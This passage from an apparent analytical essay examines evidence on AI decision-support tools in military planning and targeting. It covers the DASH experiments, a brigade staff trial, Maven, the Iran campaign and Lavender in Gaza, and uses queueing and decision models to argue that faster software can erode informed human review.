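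So DASH-2 is good evidence that software can generate weapon-target pairings very fast, but weaker evidence about decisions. A commander who needs one sound pairing gains little from the three-hundredth, and someone has to review each extra option. Colonel John Ohlund, who took over the programme from Cannon, makes the best case for having so many. He argues that a bomber can approach a target by several routes, each with its own risks and need for tankers and jammers. With many routes already worked out, the staff can switch when the situation changes.

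### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In September 2025, DASH-3 set harder problems. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan strikes, move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a Navy ship that was drifting without power. According to the official results given in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool's options were valid 97% of the time.

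If those numbers held in general, the usual trade-off between speed and quality would disappear for this task. But Ohlund gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, not ships or electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand. Ohlund said the software does not forget, but many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of the material under pressure.

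Stressing the participants was reasonable, since people in war also have to solve unfamiliar problems while tired. But the 48% only reflects how people performed under those conditions. An experienced staff working on familiar problems with its own equipment might have scored much higher, and we can't tell from DASH-3 how much higher.

The 97% is the score of the best of six commercial tools, and the best score of several tends to exaggerate what a buyer should expect. Suppose six tools are equally good, each with an 85% chance of getting any option right, and each produces 30 options. The best of the six will usually score 90% or more through luck alone. Such luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 49 points, but a headquarters that bought one of the other five tools should not count on 97%.

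According to Breaking Defense, the winning company's developers had also cleaned the data by putting all the figures into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something their algorithm could use. The one-minute planning time leaves out that work. In a real headquarters, raw reports would keep arriving and someone would have to keep cleaning them.

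Weather caused the DASH-2 error that Claude gave as an example, but DASH-3 did not fully test how the software handles it. The simulation could not model weather properly, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, or made-up outputs, from the software. That is encouraging, but software that makes nothing up can still fail to account for the weather.

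First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. She had been sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more. Her description suggests that a "viable" option still needed work. The Air Force counts generating courses of action as one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

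DASH-3 supports the third premise for one step of planning, and strongly so for unfamiliar problems with well-prepared data. It doesn't test the second premise. The published accounts mention no opposing team that could react to the plans, so nobody learned whether an enemy could have kept up with the faster planner.

### A brigade staff at Fort Polk

Army captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie reported a less tidy but more realistic trial in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They served on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where AI tools helped the staff write three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each.

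The Army tells a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and to leave the rest to its subordinates. A staff that takes 23 hours to produce an order can meet that rule if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the task arrives. With exactly 69 hours, the battalions have 46 hours to prepare. If the staff had taken 35 hours, the battalions would have had 34.

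The most interesting tool turned a spoken plan into a written order. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer spent 20 minutes at a map talking through a defensive operation, while the intelligence and artillery officers added details. Software transcribed the conversation, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had drafted an order in the Army's standard format. Other tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade send its battalions a first warning within an hour. The executive officer also used an AI tool to write awkward questions for the planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main force broke through half an hour early.

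The staff did not use AI to develop courses of action, the task that the Air Force had automated. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed them by hand, at the map. For the captains, the main benefit was more time to think. The brigade sped up the typing so that it would not have to rush its judgement, which is a different use of speed from the one in the popular OODA loop.

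The tools made mistakes that could have killed people. They got unit names wrong, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance) and invented plausible names for control measures that did not exist. Some travel-time estimates were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say that the section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything, and that a brigade without such discipline would be better off without AI.

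The trial at best suggests a speed gain. The captains write that their pace was well above what most brigade staffs achieve, but they give no figure for those staffs, and no second staff planned the same operations without AI. They were also judging their own work. They do not report whether the three orders were better than slower ones would have been. The tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that nobody was attacking, which the captains treat as a serious limitation.

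### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most famous number in this debate measures staff size, not speed or accuracy. According to CSET, the XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System in exercises to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the Iraq cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

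The comparison is therefore only of staff numbers, with performance assumed to be equal. CSET published no time per strike and no error rate for either group. It relied mainly on interviews with people who had used, managed or built the system, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. It is also unclear from CSET's wording whether the two figures cover the same jobs. The 20 are members of a cell, whereas the 2,000 may include analysts and support staff who worked elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and their engineers presumably aren't among the 20.

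The settings also differed. The corps's exercises built up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the cell in 2003 had to deal with an enemy who hid, moved and shot back, and with civilians near the targets.

A hundredfold cut in staff would be useful even if nothing got faster. A headquarters of 20 is easier to hide and move than one of 2,000, and the Army could use the other people elsewhere. But the cut doesn't prove that decisions are faster. The Army's goal for the system does involve speed: it wants firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If the same 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

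### The campaign against Iran

The argument's conclusion, that AI gives an advantage in war, needs evidence from war, because better technology has not reliably led to victory. Richards cites work by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that since 1900 the side with the more advanced technology has won only about half the time.

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the largest test so far. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to media reports collected by Al-Monitor (2026), and one of those strikes hit a school. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026).

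Together the two figures leave about 1,000 targets for the second, third and fourth days, or some 330 a day. Al-Monitor quotes a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Stanley's later total of 13,000 targets in 38 days also averages roughly 325 a day, excluding the first day. The campaign seems to have opened with one enormous day and then held a fairly steady pace.

This pattern makes the first day a poor measure of how fast anyone decided. Because the military chose when to start the campaign, planners had probably prepared most of the 1,000 targets in the preceding weeks or months, and the first day's total depended heavily on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. AI may have saved a great deal of work in that preparation. The later days are more informative, because staffs had to find new targets and reassess old ones during the fighting, but supplies of aircraft, tankers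 and bombs also limit a daily rate.

How much AI contributed is also uncertain. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and Al-Monitor could only assume that the software had played a central role. Stanley's declaration is stronger evidence that the military used AI on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many targets the same force would have struck without AI, or how many of the 2,000 were worth striking.

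General Joseph Votel, who ran US operations in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command used to leave "a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. AI's main contribution in Iran may have been to let staff examine evidence they would otherwise have ignored. That could improve decisions even if none came sooner.

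## Why a faster machine does not make the whole decision equally fast

American aircrews used to wait 20 or 30 minutes for intelligence about a new threat to reach the cockpit. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting that to two or three seconds during the war with Iran, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

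Passing the message along accounted for nearly all of the delay, because a pilot who learns of a missile battery ahead already knows to turn away. If the message took 25 minutes and the pilot needs 30 seconds to react, cutting the message time to 2.5 seconds makes that step 600 times faster. The crew turns away only about 47 times sooner, because the pilot still needs the 30 seconds. That difference hardly matters to the crew, but it matters in a headquarters, where most decisions involve far more human work.

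### The steps that stay slow

Computer engineers call the rule behind this Amdahl's law:

new time = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

If a decision takes time T and a machine speeds up the steps that account for a share p of that time, the decision still takes at least T × (1 − p), however fast the machine is.

The air tasking cycle, for example, takes 72 hours to produce a day's orders for every aircraft. In its allocation stage, planners share out aircraft, crews and tankers among the missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that this stage takes 12 to 18 hours today. They think an algorithm like the ones parcel companies use could produce a schedule in minutes, but that the stage might take "a few hours" with human review and corrections.

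Suppose allocation falls from 15 hours to 3. Then p is 15/72, or about 0.21, and s is 5, so the new cycle takes 72 × (0.79 + 0.04) = 60 hours. Making allocation five times faster shortens the whole cycle by only 17%. If the algorithm took no time and nobody reviewed its work, the cycle would still take 57 hours.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to speed up more than allocation. They say AI could accelerate steps that take 60 of the 72 hours: developing the target list, choosing weapons, allocating aircraft and writing the orders. The nominal lengths of those steps add up to 60 hours, but two of the steps overlap by 12 hours, so together they take only 48. The other 24 hours go to the commander's guidance at the start and the squadrons' planning at the end. Shrinking the 48 hours fivefold would cut the cycle to about 34 hours, a big improvement, but the cycle would still take 24 hours even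 if those steps took no time at all.

Even 34 hours is optimistic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons and plan a mission's tactics, which they say still takes experienced people. Missing data can also force a person to do part of a step that looks automatic. In one of their examples, software looking for aircraft to launch four long-range missiles at a target finds a squadron with two suitable F-35s and two available pilots. Pilots need a specific qualification for that missile, but squadrons tend to keep those records locally, so someone has to call the squadron to check.

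Approval also takes time. In *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process* (2005), Air Force majors Conner, Lambertson and Roberson treated the headquarters as a factory and looked for the slow steps where information piled up. No single timeline existed, so they built one from an Air Force manual and interviews with instructors. In their timeline, two team chiefs have reviewed the draft target list by 47 hours before the flying day. The list then goes through a legal and coalition review, a meeting of staff officers and a meeting of senior planners, which the majors called "largely redundant". The air commander or a coordination board approves it about 39 hours before the flying day. Software that drafted the list in a minute would not shorten those eight hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compared the study with the Air Force's 2024 manual and found the timelines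 about the same.

Delays also accumulate in a way that the formula misses. Conner and colleagues explain this with a game in which five players sit in a row and pass matchsticks along. Each player rolls a die and passes on that many, but can't pass on more than he has. In the first round, when nobody has a stock to draw on, an average of only about 1.6 matchsticks reach the end, even though the average roll is 3.5, because the lowest of the five rolls sets the limit. A player who rolls a six can pass on only two if the previous player handed him two. Planning is a bit more forgiving, since a staff can sometimes make up for a late start, but an allocation algorithm can't schedule targets that nobody has approved yet. In a guide to the theory that the majors used, the U.S. Air Force tells its airmen that "local efficiencies must be abolished", meaning that a workshop shouldn't speed up unless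 doing so makes the whole line move faster.

A 60-hour cycle would make the guidance behind each order half a day fresher, but it would not produce more orders, because a new cycle would still start every day. Planners might do better to keep the 72-hour cycle and use the time saved by a three-hour allocation to lock the target list 24 hours before the flying day instead of 36. That might have spared General Franks some of his frustration in 2003.

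The formula also helps check large claims. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply and apply to the whole process, it is now 50 times faster. The work that AI doesn't speed up can then have taken at most 2% of the original time. If the process once took an hour, that leaves 72 seconds for all human checks, discussion and approval combined. CSIS also says that people still review and validate the software's labels, so it seems more likely that the estimates apply to particular steps.

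### When cases arrive faster than people can check them

Amdahl's law describes a single case moving through the process. In a real headquarters, many cases need the same few people, so speeding up one step can slow the whole process.

Suppose one officer reviews proposed targets and needs six minutes for each on average, so she can clear ten an hour. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the simplest formula for a queue gives the average time between a case's arrival and her decision:

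average time = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases she can clear in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. If she can clear 10 and six arrive, a case takes 1/(10 − 6) of an hour, or 15 minutes, of which nine are waiting and six are review. If nine arrive, a case takes an hour. If 12 arrive, the queue never clears, and about 24 cases are waiting after a 12-hour shift.

Suppose the cases come from software that takes ten minutes to prepare each one. An upgrade cuts this to just under seven minutes, so the officer receives nine cases an hour instead of six. Although the software is 50% faster, preparation and review together now take about 67 minutes per case, up from about 25, so decisions come later.

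To keep up with 12 arrivals an hour, the officer has to spend less than five minutes on each. To get the average back to 15 minutes, she has to spend three minutes and 45 seconds on each.

As some steps get faster, those that people still do by hand, such as review, become the bottleneck. C4ISRNET reports that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps can now pass a target on in under one minute, so that step is unlikely to cause delays. But if each decision took six minutes to review, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would keep 100 reviewers continuously busy, though many of the decisions would presumably be quick dismissals.

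Resupply could also become the next bottleneck. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units that fire faster run out of ammunition sooner. Resupply planning relies on stock reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staffs coordinate much of it by voice, email and chat. Software could draft a delivery plan in minutes, but trucks would still have to carry the shells by road.

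The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the review work in a large air campaign. If a staff has to review 1,000 targets in a day and spends 30 minutes on each, the work takes 500 hours. That requires about 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The 30-minute figure is an illustration, since the US military has not published its review times.

The first day in Iran probably didn't require that much same-day review. In *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed months and in some cases years of planning and hit hundreds of preplanned targets. Reviewers could have checked those long before the war. If each review took 30 minutes, the later pace of some 330 targets a day would need about seven reviewers on duty around the clock.

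Preparing targets in advance saves time later, but the files may be out of date by the time they are used. Even at five minutes each, rechecking 1,000 files takes 83 hours of work, enough to keep three or four people busy for 24 hours straight.

### What people do when they can't keep up

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, compare the reviewer's position to a scene in *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go even faster.

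Hill and Gerras expect officers in a fast war to improvise in three ways. They may bundle decisions, for example by approving 50 strikes together in six minutes, which leaves about seven seconds for each. They may accept whatever the software recommends. Or they may change its settings without permission, so that it shows them less information or settles more cases automatically.

All three clear the queue, so a short queue isn't proof that anyone is checking properly. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, a system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer spoke of 36,000 targets waiting. To get through them, 21 reviewers would need about 36 days at 30 minutes per target, but less than ten hours at 20 seconds.

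American operations show signs of the same strain, though the evidence is thin. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Nobody has published how many cases were waiting or how long each review took, which would settle the question. Witnesses also told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

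Hill and Gerras conclude that keeping people at the centre of fast kill chains will almost certainly fail in high-intensity war, and that machines which kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. The argument is strong for missile defence, where the enemy controls the pace. It is much weaker for a bombing campaign, where the commander chooses the targets and can slow down. He can tell his staff to propose 100 targets a day instead of 1,000, or have the software rank them so that reviewers see the most important ones first. He would strike fewer targets, which would be a serious loss in some wars. But a backlog of 36,000 fixed installations that will still be there next week does not justify spending only 20 seconds checking each one.

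### The pressure to cut people and time

More reviewers would also help, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect pressure to use fewer. Leaders who see how fast software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgement calls need.

Removing reviewers who seem underused can cause long delays. Suppose again that 1,000 targets arrive each day, at random times through the day and night, and that each takes an average of 30 minutes to review. With 25 reviewers on duty, the queue formula for multiple reviewers gives an average wait of about two minutes before someone picks up a new target. Each reviewer is idle for a sixth of the time, so it is easy to mistake this spare capacity for waste. If a manager removes four reviewers, the remaining 21 can still just handle the average load, but they have almost no slack when several targets arrive together,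 and the average wait rises to nearly three hours.

Conner and colleagues found a similar problem in air planning. They put staff numbers and task lengths for a war of 600 flights a day into project-planning software, then overlapped five daily orders. At peak moments, the team that writes the orders and one of the two teams that build the attack plan needed twice the people they had, even under the generous assumptions that every post was filled, everyone was trained and all the computers worked. The task lengths were notional, so the model shows roughly where the peaks come but not exactly how high they are.

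A shorter cycle would ease those peaks. If preparation took 24 hours instead of 72, only one order would be in preparation at any time instead of three, and planners would no longer have to split their attention. A headquarters could then decide to send two-thirds of them home, leaving few people who could do the work by hand if the software failed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count this loss of resilience among the risks. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations test whether they could still go back to human decision-making, which means keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge it requires.

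### The best moment to decide

Waiting costs opportunities, but it also brings evidence. A small model shows how the two trade off.

Suppose a staff has to judge whether a truck is a rocket launcher. At first they might as well toss a coin, but their chance of error falls as evidence comes in:

chance of error after t minutes = ½ · exp(−t/τ)

The Greek letter τ (tau) measures how slowly the staff learn. If τ is 10 minutes, their chance of error halves about every seven minutes. Meanwhile the truck may drive off:

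chance that the opportunity survives = exp(−t/L)

L is how long such opportunities last on average. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs H, and a lost opportunity is worth nothing. The expected value of deciding after t minutes is then

V(t) = exp(−t/L) × [1 − ((1 + H)/2) · exp(−t/τ)]

The part in square brackets is the chance of being right minus H times the chance of being wrong.

The best moment comes when one more minute of evidence is worth exactly as much as the risk of losing the truck. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

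((1 + H)/(2τ)) · exp(−t/τ) = (1/L) × [1 − ((1 + H)/2) · exp(−t/τ)]

The left side is the gain from fewer errors, and the right side is the expected loss from a truck that leaves. Collecting the exponential terms gives exp(−t/τ) = 2τ/[(1 + H)(L + τ)], and taking logarithms gives the best time:

t* = τ · ln[(1 + H)(L + τ)/(2τ)]

As an illustration, let L be 60 minutes and H be 9, so that one wrong strike cancels out nine right ones.

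| Learning time τ | Decide after | Chance of error | Chance the truck is still there | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 5 min | 30% | 92% | −1.87 |
| 10 min | 20 min | 6.8% | 72% | 0.23 |
| 10 min | 36 min (best) | 1.4% | 55% | 0.47 |
| 5 min | 10 min | 6.8% | 85% | 0.27 |
| 5 min | 21 min (best) | 0.8% | 71% | 0.65 |

Faster learning helps. If a second drone or better software cuts τ from ten minutes to five, the best moment comes 15 minutes sooner, the chance of error nearly halves and the truck is more likely to be there.

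Shortening the deadline alone lowers the expected value of the decision. If the staff's τ is still 10 and a general orders them to decide within 20 minutes, the expected value drops by half. If they decide at five minutes, they are wrong 30% of the time. In this example, not striking, which is worth zero, is better than acting on any decision made in the first 16 minutes.

The fourth row shows what is probably the most likely mistake. A headquarters gets a tool that doubles the speed of learning, sees that it could decide sooner, and demands decisions in ten minutes. Its expected value is then 0.27, well below the 0.47 it had when it waited longer without the tool.

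When the enemy shortens the deadline, the commander is right to hurry, but she is worse off than before. If launchers stay for only 20 minutes on average, the best moment moves from 36 minutes to 27, the chance of error rises to 3.3%, and the expected value falls to 0.17. For a warship far from civilian air traffic, facing what may be a missile, L might be one minute and the penalty for a false alarm 0.1. With τ still at ten minutes, the formula gives a negative time, which means the commander should fire at once.

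Nobody can measure H, which covers dead civilians, wasted missiles and political damage. Yet the best time depends heavily on it, and raising H from 9 to 99 adds 23 minutes. The model also assumes that every minute brings new evidence. If the drone has returned to base and no other sensor can look, waiting only gives the truck time to leave. Waiting also won't correct a mistake that appears in every file the staff consult.

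### Can AI speed up the checking too?

AI can also speed up verification. It could find older images of the same site, compare a target with the latest no-strike list or point a second sensor at the truck. This lowers τ in the model and lets a reviewer clear more cases from the queue without checking each one less carefully.

Faster data gathering could free much of analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. If software made the gathering ten times faster, analysts could finish a 100-minute job in about 13 minutes with the same three minutes of analysis, or use the full 100 minutes and spend 90 of them on analysis, 30 times as long as before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also say that a staff that plans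 faster can use the time saved to review more options.

A second check helps only if it brings new evidence. Suppose image-recognition software mislabels 10% of drilling trucks as launchers. If a radar or a human source also mislabels 10%, and its mistakes are independent of the software's, only 1% of drilling trucks will be mislabelled by both. If the second check is another program with similar training looking at the same picture, it may repeat most of the first one's mistakes, and the staff will become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

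People also have to keep checking the information. In theory, these systems make double-checking easier, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will assume the software has already done it. They add that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides, who validates the information and who oversees the result. That could mean giving a named officer the time the software saved and the authority to delay a strike until a second source has reported.

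There is little public evidence on whether this works in war, and some of it is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars into the US military's early use of AI in Somalia, reports that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced, with no sign that AI reduced it. The rise may have had other causes, such as a change in the number of strikes or the rules for them, and the software has improved a great deal since. But if the software automatically led to better verification, one would expect some trace of it in those figures.

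## What informed judgement requires

Suppose a staff estimates a 95% chance that a truck is a rocket launcher. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, call this estimate a prediction because it fills in missing information from the available data. Deciding whether 95% is enough to fire still takes judgement, which they define as specifying payoffs, or how much each possible outcome matters.

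If a wrong strike again costs H times what a correct one is worth, striking makes sense only when the chance p that the truck is a launcher is high enough:

p > H/(1 + H)

The probability p has to be above 90% if the truck stands in an empty field and H is 9, but above 99% if it stands on a crowded street and H is 99. So 95% is enough in the field but not on the street. A better sensor can raise p, but it can't determine what H should be.

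### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that relying on AI makes people more important in war. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so armed forces will make many more of them. Each prediction needs good data behind it and a judgement about what to do with it, so data and judgement become more valuable, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

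They allow an exception when a commander can specify in advance which action should follow which prediction. A single judgement then covers any number of cases, and a machine can carry it out, as in the automatic mode of the Aegis air defence system. When cases vary too much for a rule, somebody has to judge each one, and that person may be quite junior.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the amount of data and the difficulty of the judgement:

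| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They expect war to combine poor data with difficult judgement more often than business does. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI benefits from many chances to train and from companies that obey the law, while wars are rare and lawless. He recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas objected that the software had to assume things about enemy missiles that the enemy could change on the day of battle.

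A shortage of data is now a weaker objection for some tasks. A campaign that strikes 13,000 targets in 38 days produces many examples, provided someone finds out what each target really was.

AI that proposes whole plans is a harder test of the argument, because what it does looks a lot like judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about software that recognised images, translated text and planned routes. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a newer system might work. It ranks the targets and matches aircraft and bombs to the one the analyst picks. When the target is about to leave, it offers a new plan using only aircraft already in the air, and warns that their bomb has a larger blast radius.

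A system can't rank plans without weighing one outcome against another. Suppose plan A has a 95% chance of destroying a launcher and would kill five civilians on average, while plan B has an 80% chance and would kill an average of 0.5. Plan A ranks first only if the software counts a civilian death as less than a thirtieth of a destroyed launcher. Either somebody chose that weight or the software learned it from older plans. A commander who sees only the ranking may not know that the weight exists.

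The distinction between prediction and judgement still holds, but it no longer matches the division between machines and people. Goldfarb and Lindsay went too far in saying that AI is of little help with political preferences and moral values. A language model can lay out a trade-off clearly, and it could learn to predict which plan a particular general would choose. That would still be a prediction, and it would be most likely to fail in a situation the general has never faced. The general would remain responsible for the result.

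Another weakness of the bread-and-butter argument is that judgement can become more valuable without armies supplying more of it. A household with ten times as much bread and the same amount of butter may just spread the butter thinner. In much the same way, reviewers who approve a long queue of targets in seconds are giving less judgement to each one.

### What a commander's intuition is

Many officers would say that good commanders judge quickly because they have an eye for it, which the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*. He described it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that ordinary minds miss or reach only after long study (quoted in Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026, *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*). He thought that it was partly talent and that experience and education developed it.

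Psychologists have since worked out much of what this eye consists of. In the 1980s Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list their options. The researchers expected them to compare two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and adjusted it if they saw a problem. They considered another only if they couldn't fix the first. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making, and researchers have found it in military command too. An experienced commander who decides this way has little use for a long list of options, but a tool that helped her test her own idea could be valuable.

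As a young psychologist in the Israeli military, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed, but he still felt sure of his judgement.

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to settle when to trust intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to contain reliable cues, and the person needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A building about to collapse usually gives signs of it, and a fire officer soon finds out whether he read them correctly.

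Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker because luck matters a lot in both, but good moves reliably improve the odds. This means there are useful cues to learn. The bigger problem is getting practice and feedback, since most officers spend most of their careers in peacetime, and a staff may never learn whether the truck it destroyed was a launcher.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A targeting staff that recorded every man killed in a strike as a fighter would also see its hunches confirmed, even when they were wrong.

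People can be expert at one part of their job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real skill among photo interpreters and poor performance among intelligence analysts, who may well work in the same headquarters. A general might be very good at sensing when an enemy brigade is about to break, but no better than a newspaper reader at predicting whether bombing will bring down the enemy's government. He may feel equally confident about both judgements. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, so weak reports that repeat one another can make people very confident.

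### When an approval counts as informed

Informed judgement is a choice by someone who understands its basis, has real alternatives, and has the time and authority to refuse. An officer who approves a strike that software has suggested should meet five conditions:

- She knows where the information came from and how old it is.
- She can see the alternatives, including other explanations of the evidence and the option of not striking.
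- She has enough time to examine them.
- She knows how the software tends to fail.
- She has the authority to refuse, and a sound refusal won't damage her career.

Knowing how software fails is more useful than knowing how often it fails. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared seeker for a cloudy day. An officer who knows that the tool handles weather badly will check the forecast, but if she only knows that 70% of its suggestions are valid, she won't know what to check.

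Formal authority to refuse a target can mean little in practice. Talbert, an Army reserve officer and data scientist, points out in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Talbert also wants systems to hide their confidence scores until the analyst has recorded a view, and wants whoever authorises a strike to explain in one sentence why the target qualifies at that moment. Hiding the score seems the better idea, because a tired officer can paste the same sentence into every file. Talbert accepts that people may end up following the procedures without thinking.

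A reviewer's rejection rate is a rough check on whether she is properly examining the targets that the software proposes. If about one in ten of those targets is wrong and she rejects five in 1,000, she catches at most five of roughly 100 mistakes.

In missile defence, a ship's captain can't meet these conditions for each missile, since the ship may have less than 90 seconds to respond. He has to meet them earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode. He needs to know what else is flying nearby, how the system has failed before, and when to turn it off.

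### Options that never reach the commander

Commanders may not see all the alternatives, because software can remove some before anyone looks. Talbert calls this the triage trap. For example, if a screen shows a pilot's commander one highlighted building while the aircraft runs low on fuel, the commander is left to approve or reject that building. This differs from automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Even a sceptical commander may choose badly in the triage trap, because the software never showed the better option.

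Talbert saw an example while playing the enemy in a training exercise. His team was using AI to search hotel camera feeds for a member of the other side, who left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's feed below others that seemed to match better. The team found him only after another sensor suggested he had left. An analyst then rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert notes that this illustrates the problem but doesn't prove how common it is.

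Junior officers have always filtered information for generals, who never looked at every photograph. But a general could ask his officers why they left something out, and he probably knew their biases, such as one officer's tendency to worry too much about tanks. Software is harder to question in that way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry that headquarters using similar models will all miss the same things.

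AI can also give commanders more options by finding them in information that General Votel's former command had too few analysts to read. A headquarters needs to know whether its filter discards anything important.

Checking a random sample of the images that software discards can show whether it is missing anything important. Suppose it discards 1,000 images a day, 2% of which show something a commander would want to know about. An analyst who checks 50 of them at random each day will find one such image a day on average. The chance of finding none is about 36% on any one day, but less than 0.1% over a week. Talbert would go further and have doctrine state when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

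### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The hardest case is the reported use of AI in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to The Conversation, the Israeli military used the Habsora, or Gospel, system to identify buildings and facilities to bomb. Lavender, the system at the centre of the dispute over review times, marked people rather than buildings.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one officer, who said he used the time only to make sure the target was a man. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Ynet's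 summary of the published testimony, the intelligence unit estimated 90% accuracy by checking a random sample, and the military then approved the system for wide use.

If that is accurate, the approvals failed most of the five conditions. Checking that a marked person is male catches few errors when most of the people wrongly marked are also men. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 names, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 8.2%.

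Somebody had also made the important judgement in advance, by deciding that a 90% accurate list was good enough. By the formula p > H/(1 + H), this makes sense only if a wrong strike does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. Abraham's sources said the list included low-ranking members and that the army usually struck people at home, often with their families. A correct strike on a junior fighter achieves comparatively little, and a wrong one can kill a family with no military benefit, so it is hard to see how the harm could be below that limit.

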